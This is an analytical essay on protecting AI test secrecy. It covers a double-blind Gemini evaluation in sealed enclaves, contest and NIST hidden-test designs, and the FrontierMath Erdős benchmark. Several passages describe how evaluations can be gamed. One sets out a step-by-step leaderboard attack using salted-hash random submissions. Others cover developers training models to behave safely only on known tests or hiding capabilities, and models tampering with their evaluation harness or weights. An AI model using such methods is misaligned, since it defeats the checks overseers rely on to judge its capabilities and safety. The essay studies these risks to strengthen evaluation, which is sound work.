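Testing a closed model can expose questions that an independent coordinator has kept secret for months. The developer of a closed model does not release its weights, the numbers the model learns in training, so an evaluator normally sends each question to the developer's servers in readable form. After one run, the questions stay secret only if the developer neither keeps nor reuses them.

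On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot meant to avoid this problem. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested a Gemini Flash Lite model without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their prompts. The evaluators were the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, which Brundage describes in *The Launch of AVERI* as a US non-profit think tank working on outside audits of advanced AI. AVERI used prompts from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. The non-profit OpenMined supplied the software that coordinated the tests.

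Evaluators can test open-weight models on their own computers, but developers of closed models rarely allow that. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say in the partners' joint technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, that they know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator an unprotected copy of frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret. Evaluators have instead relied on contracts and on promises not to log their queries, such as zero data retention. Even an honest developer could break such a promise by accidentally including test prompts in a later training run.

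A leak can especially damage a safety test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to behave safely only on them, or to hide what it can do. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially badly, which makes the evaluators' results harder to trust.

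### An unusual use of "double-blind"

In the Gemini pilot, "double-blind" means that the developer cannot see the test and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights. This differs from clinical trials, where blinding hides who received which treatment.

The pilot hid the prompts from Google, which is task blinding. It also hid the weights from the evaluators, which protected Google's trade secrets but did not make the score more accurate. The graders were not blinded. AVERI's staff graded the responses to the MLCommons prompts, and they knew whose responses they were reading because they were testing only one model.

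### How the sealed hardware works

A computer's operator can normally read its memory or run a different program from the one a customer asked for. Confidential computing guards against both with a secure enclave, a sealed environment that even the operator cannot see inside.

The protection starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything written to disk. Someone who removed the memory or the disk would therefore find only scrambled data.

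The participants also need proof of which software is running, which is called attestation. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The chip then signs a report containing these hashes, a random number supplied by the participant, and a new public key. The random number prevents the operator from passing off an old report as a new one. Participants compare the hashes with those of the software they expect. Only if every hash matches do they send their data, encrypted with the public key so that only that enclave can read it.

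A matching hash is useful only if participants know what the software does, so they need its source code and a way to rebuild exactly the same file from it. If even one honest person rebuilds the file and gets a different hash, that is enough to expose a substitution. The chip's lowest layers of software are closed-source, so participants have to trust the manufacturer for those.

Attestation would not stop an approved program from copying the data to someone else. The enclave's operating system therefore has to block remote logins and restrict outgoing messages.

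### Approving code that is partly secret

Trask and colleagues explain the next step with a classic puzzle, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both inspect a short program that compares two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes everything. They confirm that the enclave is running this program, then each uploads their balance.

In an AI test, the program itself may contain secrets. Google would not want to reveal all the code that runs Gemini, and an evaluator may want to hide part of its grading method. Each side can black out its sensitive lines, and a separate tool checks that those lines use only operations from an approved list. The list allows adding two arrays of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. The other side can then approve the code without reading every line.

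The full procedure has six steps:

1. One party rents an enclave and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Both parties check the attestation.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
4. Each party uploads its code and its secret material through an encrypted connection.
5. Each party reviews the other's code, with the secret lines blacked out, and approves it.
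6. The enclave runs the code and sends the results to whoever the parties agreed should receive them.

OpenMined's program, PySyft, handles the uploads and approvals. The pilot used an Nvidia H100 graphics processor and an Intel processor, rented from Google Cloud. Google uploaded its model's weights, and AVERI uploaded its encrypted prompts.

The model's responses left the enclave, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them, although the published diagram of the method shows only aggregate scores leaving. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

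### Two prompt sets and no scores

AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives harmful responses to hazardous requests. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. The pilot drew on a reserve set that no model had processed. Its topics included weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

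Neither the partners' technical report nor the announcements by Google DeepMind and OpenMined contain any scores, and the report does not give the number of prompts in either test. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the report for the pilot's findings, but those findings concern the technology. The pilot is therefore evidence that organisations can run a test this way, but not of how safely Gemini responded.

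If the partners release a score later, readers will also need to know the number of prompts. If a model gave no harmful responses to 30 independent prompts, the exact 95% interval for its rate of harmful responses would still extend to about 12%, compared with 0.4% for 1,000 independent prompts.

The claim to be first is also fairly narrow. In 2024, OpenMined tried an earlier version with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, using the public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a prototype for running safety benchmarks in sealed hardware when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other. MLCommons had used Google's enclaves to evaluate encrypted medical-imaging models. The 2026 test was new in using a commercial language model and a closed benchmark, both of which their owners had reason to protect.

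### Google on both sides of the lock

In the pilot, Google both operated the computer hosting the enclave and owned the model being tested. This weakens the usual argument for enclaves, which is that the company operating the computer and the company that made the chip would have to collude to access the protected data. That argument is reassuring when neither company has any interest in the data.

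Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so Google could in principle have vouched for a false report without help from a chipmaker. There is no sign that it did. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement requires more trust in Google.

The check on secret code was also incomplete. Gemini relies on Google's own versions of some basic operations, and the team decided that replacing them with open-source versions would take too much work, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted the set-up. Trask and colleagues don't say whether the Singapore institute did the same.

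This is the most serious gap, because a model has to process prompts in readable form. Google's server program communicated through a channel that connects programs on the same machine, which makes an accidental leak less likely, but the uninspected code may have had another way to send data out.

Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, because the build requires private signing keys. However, they can read its source code, and outside reviewers have validated the build process.

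| Party | What the pilot protected | What the party still had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| AVERI and the Singapore institute | Their prompts and the model's responses | Google's uninspected code, its attestation service and its operating-system builds, as well as the chips |
| Google | The model's weights and secret code | The chips, and the software that controlled what left the enclave |
| Readers of the technical report | Nothing of their own | The partners' account of what they ran |

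Half of the technical report's 30 authors are affiliated with Google. One of them, Andrew Trask, is also affiliated with OpenMined, which lists Google among its early funders. The evaluators were also co-authors, so the report is not Google's account alone, but nobody outside the partnership has published a check of the pilot. Such a check could usefully start with the attestation records.

Systems like this often contain mistakes, even when the basic design is sound. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a Meta system that processes private messages in enclaves and, like the pilot, uses Nvidia's confidential processors. The auditors found 28 problems, eight severe enough that attackers could have bypassed the privacy protections. The pilot used different software, so these faults may not apply to it, but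 its partners would benefit from a similar audit.

Even with these gaps, the pilot protected the prompts better than an ordinary test with a no-logging promise. On a normal server, one wrong setting can save prompts to a log that someone later uses for training. The enclave prevents most accidents of this kind, but it protects less well against a determined developer who controls the cloud, the attestation service and part of the code.

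### Earlier exposure and repeated attempts

Sealing the run does not show whether anyone had exposed the prompts earlier. For AILuminate, the partners addressed this by using prompts from the reserve set. The people who wrote them worked under strict confidentiality rules, and MLCommons did not share the prompts broadly even within its own working groups. This is good evidence that the prompts had not been exposed, but it depends on MLCommons' record-keeping, not on encryption. OpenMined describes the Singapore prompts as unreleased, but they could still have been used earlier on another company's servers.

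A developer can also prepare for a secret prompt without seeing it. AILuminate's 12,000 practice prompts are public, and some of the reserve prompts may closely resemble them. Practising on the public prompts could raise the score on the reserve set, as training on restated problems did with MuSR. The higher score reflects a real improvement if practice makes the model safer in general, but it overstates the model's safety elsewhere if the model only learns to recognise the style of the test.

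Secrecy also does not prevent a developer from testing many versions and publishing the best result. According to Trask and colleagues, one company did this with 27 versions on Chatbot Arena. Suppose 27 versions each respond safely to 90% of prompts, and each takes a sealed test of 1,000 prompts. If chance affects each score independently, the best score will on average be almost 2 percentage points too high, even though the developer never sees a prompt.

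The approval step offers a remedy. A test runs only if both parties agree, so an evaluator knows how many tests it has approved for a developer and can publish that number. It could also register in advance which version and which run will count.

### A model from June 2025

Readers of a safety score usually want to know about the model people use now, but this test used an older one. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview of the tested model to June 17, 2025, more than 14 months before the announcement. Google had a newer version by March 2026, when it published *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026). The partners call the tested model "frontier-class", which is generous for an older model from Google's lightweight line.

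Even if it used the newest model, a sealed test would not prove that the public service uses the same weights. Attestation shows which software started in the enclave, but in the pilot Google sent the weights in separately. Trask and colleagues do not describe comparing them with the weights behind the public service. That service may also have different instructions or safety filters, which can affect its answers as much as the weights do.

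One solution is for the public service to provide attestation as well. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes its approved versions of the model, the surrounding software and the standing instructions. An evaluator could compare those with the versions in the sealed test. An easier but weaker check is to send the public practice prompts to both systems and see whether the responses differ more than chance would explain.

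### Faults that secrecy can hide

A sealed test can still measure the wrong thing. MLCommons warns that a good AILuminate result means only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to assess, rather than taking them from real users. The choice of prompts also adds considerable random variation to the results.

Secrecy makes faulty prompts and grading mistakes harder to find. OpenAI discovered the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified because its reviewers could read them. Google cannot read AVERI's prompts or the responses, so it cannot object that a prompt was ambiguous or that a grader misjudged a harmless answer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, published in ICLR Blogposts, also warns that people who run private benchmarks may have business ties to the companies they test, and that their graders' personal preferences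 can favour some models.

A third organisation could review a sample of the prompts and grades under the same confidentiality rules. The evaluator could also retire and publish part of the prompt set after each test. Either step would let others check for mistakes without giving Google the unpublished prompts.

### Larger models and less paperwork

Trask and colleagues plan to return to the gaps in code inspection and attestation. They also want to test larger models, which need many processors connected by encrypted links. The pilot's model ran on a single graphics processor.

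Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacles were legal agreements and code review, not speed. Citing Nvidia's figures, they put the computing overhead at less than 5%. They hope standard tools will eventually handle most of the legal and review work, so that checking a sealed test becomes as easy as looking for the padlock icon in a web browser.

They also speculate that enclaves could help test models with advanced hacking skills. If a model tampered with its harness or weights, the hashes would stop matching and the enclave would shut down. However, the procedure they describe hashes each layer of software as it loads, so the enclave would have to keep checking throughout the test to catch later tampering.

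## Sealed contests, hidden test sets and unsolved problems

The Gemini pilot needed sealed hardware because its evaluators wanted to test a closed model on secret prompts and keep those prompts secret afterwards. Organisers don't need such hardware if they use each task only once or if developers hand over their models for testing. They can also set unsolved problems, which have no known answers to hide.

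### A sealed exam for language models

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, March 2026) proposes an occasional exam for language models, based on the International Mathematical Olympiad. It reports no results.

Developers would know the rules in advance, including the input format, the time limits and the scoring method. They would not know the tasks, or even whether the exam would involve reasoning, extracting facts from documents or something else. Each developer would submit one frozen system before anyone revealed a task. The organisers would run every system in the same harness, then publish the tasks, the scoring code and the harness.

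In the sample rules, a system has 30 seconds per item and can write at most 1,000 characters. Systems with tools compete in a separate track, where they can make three tool calls per item and search only a document collection that the organisers supply. That would prevent a system from looking up answers on the web.

The proposed Olympiad differs from existing contests mainly by hiding the type of task. Language researchers have long run "shared tasks" with hidden answers, but they usually announce the format well in advance, so entrants can build a system for that format alone. First Proof's entrants also know what kind of problem to expect, which is why the ProofCouncil team could collect 30 suitable practice problems. Such practice would help much less in the Olympiad.

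The single submission prevents developers from picking their luckiest result. A company could still build many versions, but it would have to choose one before seeing any exam scores.

These protections are weaker for closed models. A developer could commit to a version and let the organisers query it over the internet, but the developer would then receive the tasks, and the organisers could not confirm which version had answered.

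Cruz and Aji support their case with two studies of GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. In one, researchers wrote new problems in the same style, and accuracy fell by up to 13% for some families of models, which is good evidence for using new tasks. In the other, researchers corrected faulty problems in the original set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors before the correction, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. Cruz and Aji cite this as a reason to run every model in one harness, but a common harness would not have fixed the faulty problems. The researchers could correct the problems because the set was public.

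### What contests require of their organisers

The organisers of the proposed Olympiad would have to find the tasks through an open call, check them against published material, and look for ambiguities and loopholes in the scoring. They would publish a hash of the encrypted tasks before running any system. They would normally bar task authors from entering the same round. In return, Cruz and Aji would offer authors public credit, a citable publication and perhaps prizes.

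The organisers would also need rules for things that go wrong. If they found a scoring error during the exam, they would have to disclose it, fix it and rerun every submission. Cruz and Aji suggest allowing only one retry, and only after a temporary infrastructure fault. Such a rule would have helped First Proof in June, when ProofCouncil lost an answer because of service errors.

Cruz and Aji see their exam as a complement to ordinary benchmarks, whereas Sculley and colleagues would make AI competitions the field's standard of rigour. They define a competition as independent teams attempting the same task in parallel, within a limited period and under an objective scoring rule. Because the teams work at the same time, one team's published solution cannot end up in another's training data before the deadline. Later researchers would repeat the procedure with new tasks instead of rerunning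 the old ones.

This would require a steady supply of tasks and great care. Kaggle's organisers have given away answers without publishing them. For a contest on detecting artificial signals in radio telescope data, they processed the files in order of their correct labels and left the timestamps unchanged, so contestants could infer the labels from the timestamps. The software that added the artificial signals also used lower numerical precision than the background data, and that tiny difference was enough to identify the signals. In an earthquake contest, a few teams found a research paper that described the hidden test data and included a graph of it.

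### NIST's hidden test sets

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) keeps its test data secret so that it can reuse it. NIST announced its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) on July 27, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Testing was due to begin in August.

Participation is voluntary. Data owners can contribute an unpublished dataset with a task, and NIST measures how well leading models perform that task. Developers can submit models, which NIST tests in order of arrival. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it protects both the datasets and the models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material.

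NIST promises in its *AITE Overview* to post the results of every submitted system and name the organisation that submitted it. This is a useful safeguard against selective reporting.

NIST plans four phases without fixed dates. In the first, it will accept very few outside tests and models while it works out its procedures. It will then widen the range of tasks, increase the number of tests and models, and finally keep the programme growing as needs change. It eventually aims to have hundreds of tasks.

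The programme started with three tests that combine images and text. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the first scores, all for one unnamed open-source model from autumn 2025. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

| Subject | What the model has to do | Items | Measure | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Give the probabilities that an image shows two dots, one or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
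| Human genome | Judge whether a set of genetic variants was identified correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.5606 (0.5492–0.5721) |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Weighted cost of errors | 0.0688 (0.0309–0.104) |

On the genome test, the model seems to have done worse than guessing. The measure gives equal weight to the false alarm rate and the miss rate. If it is their plain average, as its name suggests, random guessing would score 0.5, which is below the model's whole interval. The quantum dot score may be poor as well. If NIST averages the squared error over the three probabilities, a model that always assigned each a probability of one third would score no worse than 0.22.

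One example model is weak evidence about the state of the art. NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, though it thinks some generalisation may become possible once the programme has many more datasets.

### How scores reveal hidden answers

Every score the organisers publish reveals something about the answers, even if they never show anyone a question. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a leaderboard shows exact scores. A contestant who can read the questions can change one answer, resubmit, and see whether the score goes up. About 1,000 submissions would reveal every correct answer.

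AITE's developers cannot read the questions, so they cannot choose which answer to change. But they could still exploit the scores with programs that give random but repeatable answers. Such a program could add a salt to each question's file, hash the result, and answer yes if the hash ends in an even digit. Each new salt gives a new random set of answers, which stays the same whenever that salt is reused.

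By luck, some of these programs will score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The developer reverses the answers of those that scored below 50%, so nearly all the programs now do slightly better than chance on this test. The final entry runs all of them on each question and gives the majority answer.

With n questions, each program beats guessing by about 0.4/√n on average. After k submissions, the final entry's expected score is roughly Φ(0.8 × √(k/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

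| Earlier submissions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 53% | 51% |
| 100 | 79% | 60% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 79% | 60% |

The final entry has no ability and would score 50% on new questions. Allouah and Duchi's attack on language-model leaderboards also combined submissions that had scored well by chance. Honest developers can unintentionally do something similar on a smaller scale by making many small changes and keeping those that raise the score.

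Organisers can limit the number of submissions, use larger test sets, or decide the final result on a second set that they use only once, as Kaggle does. They can also publish less precise scores. On the genome test, NIST gives the error rate to four decimal places. If the 10,000 items are evenly split between correct and incorrect variants, one changed answer moves the rate by 0.0001, the smallest change that four decimal places can show. The 95% interval is more than 0.02 wide, so readers would lose little if NIST rounded to two decimal places.

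NIST's road map does not mention a limit on repeated submissions, although the participation agreement may set one. Posting every result with the submitter's name at least shows who submits often.

### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Erdős on September 1, 2026. All its problems are public, but nobody had solved any of them as of August.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on a website, and 652 were still open when he chose 68 conjectures from 65 numbered problems for an AI benchmark. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). He had previously criticised using the whole list as a benchmark, because many of its problems were obscure and turned out to be easy.

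A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A program called Comparator confirms that the system proved the original statement and did not add assumptions or tamper with the check. The organisers therefore don't need a known answer or a panel of referees like First Proof's, but they do need accurate Lean versions of the conjectures. Fifty of these versions came from an existing library, and Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18, which Bloom reviewed.

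Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

At launch, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.4% to 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none, which gives each an interval of 0% to 5.3%. The 2–0 split between Astra and each of the other models is not significant in the McNemar test (p = 0.5), so these scores alone do not establish that Astra was better.

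Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets or a different set-up. Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once across all attempts, including the official run.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
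| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

They kept the official score at 3%, since the five solutions had cost over $220,000 in computing, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. The extra attempts suggest that a second official run would give the same score, because Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time for less than $300 and never solved another problem that cheaply. The exact interval is wide because a different selection of problems could have given a different score. It also assumes that the conjectures are independent, although seven of them concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums all differ), and a single insight might solve several.

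The official run also did not keep to its budget. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the harness used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Many attempts therefore cost more than $540. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and rejected the solution to problem 1, which had cost $405. Counting it would have raised the score to 4.4%. Their correction enforces the stated limit, but the harness gave Astra the wrong remaining budget during the run, and the correct figure might have changed how Astra paced its work.

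The score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a proof and still fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an 18-page proof for another Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by October 29. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. The 17 solutions combine everyone's attempts, at any cost and with any amount of human help, so they are not a benchmark score of 25%.

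### What can leak from an unsolved problem

No solution to these problems was known before August 2026, so a model trained before then could not have memorised a published one. Every model that Epoch AI had tested by October 29 had a training cutoff in June or earlier. An obscure paper could contain a proof that everyone overlooked, but this is unlikely for problems that specialists have studied for decades.

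Models have, however, read partial results on unsolved problems, failed approaches to them, and methods that worked on related problems. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's view that contamination is a matter of degree. At one extreme, a model repeats a solution from the literature. Towards the other extreme, it combines known techniques in a new way, which can be legitimate research.

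Problem 1, which dates from 1931, shows how hard it is to separate the two. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Earlier mathematicians had built sets whose largest number was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes. The earlier constructions were published and could have been in its training data, but they did not contain this result. Adamczewski and Bloom say that experts have yet to digest the new proofs, so it is too early to judge how much in them is new.

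Developers can also prepare for public problems. A company could spend millions of dollars on these 68 conjectures, keep any proofs private and train its next model on them. The model would then reproduce solutions unknown outside the company. There is no evidence that a company has done this, but the absence of a published proof would not rule it out.

### When solved problems drop out

Published solutions will eventually enter the training data of new models, so Epoch AI plans to remove problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

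Removing solved problems works for the newer model but is unfair to an older one that solved some of them. If Epoch AI removed all 17 problems solved by October 29, Astra's official score would fall from 2 of 68 to 0 of 51. A later model that solved one of the remaining 51 would appear to be ahead, although Astra had solved two problems without seeing an answer. Any older model would score zero on the filtered set, because the problems it had solved would be among those removed.

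The remaining problems are also likely to be harder, so scores on the filtered set are not comparable with those from the launch. Epoch AI can still use all 68 problems for a fair comparison of models whose training ended before August 2026. Epoch AI notes that later models' failures remain informative. If a new model cannot solve a problem that an older one solved, even though it may have seen the solution, the new model is probably weaker at mathematics.

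### Should a test be public?

Secrecy is useful because models can memorize published material. Every major language model that Sculley and colleagues had tried contained detailed information about the contents of Kaggle's standard test sets. A secret test also makes it harder for developers to tune their systems to particular questions, deliberately or not.

Supporters of public tests can point to the mistakes outsiders have found in GSM8K and SWE-bench Verified. Kaggle learned of many of its leaks from the large community examining its contests. Cruz and Aji add that researchers learn little from a change in score if they cannot see the tasks.

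AITE's genome result, a score worse than guessing, could mean that the model misread the images or misunderstood the instructions, or that some of the labels were reversed. Any specialist could check a sample of the answers if the test were public. Because it isn't, readers have to rely on NIST and the people who supplied the data.

NIST is a good candidate to hold a benchmark's private questions because it does not sell AI models. But a neutral holder can still make mistakes, and some private benchmarks do not have one. Secure hardware can reduce how much developers and evaluators need to trust each other, but it does not let the public inspect the questions.

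### Releasing the tasks after use

Both sides can get much of what they want if organisers keep the tasks secret until the run and publish them afterwards. Cruz and Aji would require this, and First Proof already does it. Outsiders can then check the tasks and the grading, but they will find any mistakes too late to improve that round.

Organisers lose little by publishing tasks they have already sent to closed models on the developers' servers, because by the standard of Sculley and colleagues those tasks have already leaked. If the models run on machines that the organisers control, publication gives up a test set that could have stayed secret and useful for years. NIST therefore has a better reason to keep its data secret than the organisers of a contest for closed models.

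The main drawback of the compromise is that it constantly needs new tasks. An interval 20 percentage points wide requires about 106 independent tasks if the expected score is 50%. First Proof uses ten problems per batch, so it would need eleven batches, which would take more than three years at its 2026 pace. The models would have changed several times by then. Few organisers have a supply of new tasks like CASP's, so most have to persuade experts to write tasks that will stay secret for a few months and be largely unsuitable for reuse after one test.

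New tasks also make it harder to measure progress between rounds. Organisers could publish half the tasks and reuse the other half in the next round to link the two, but only if the first round did not expose them. Otherwise they need to run an older system on the new tasks as a baseline, as in CASP.

Unsolved problems have the advantage that mathematicians have already written them. But they also run out, and a quarter of Bloom's selection was gone within about two months of the launch. His website listed nearly 600 other open problems in August, but he had passed over those when he chose the most interesting and difficult ones.
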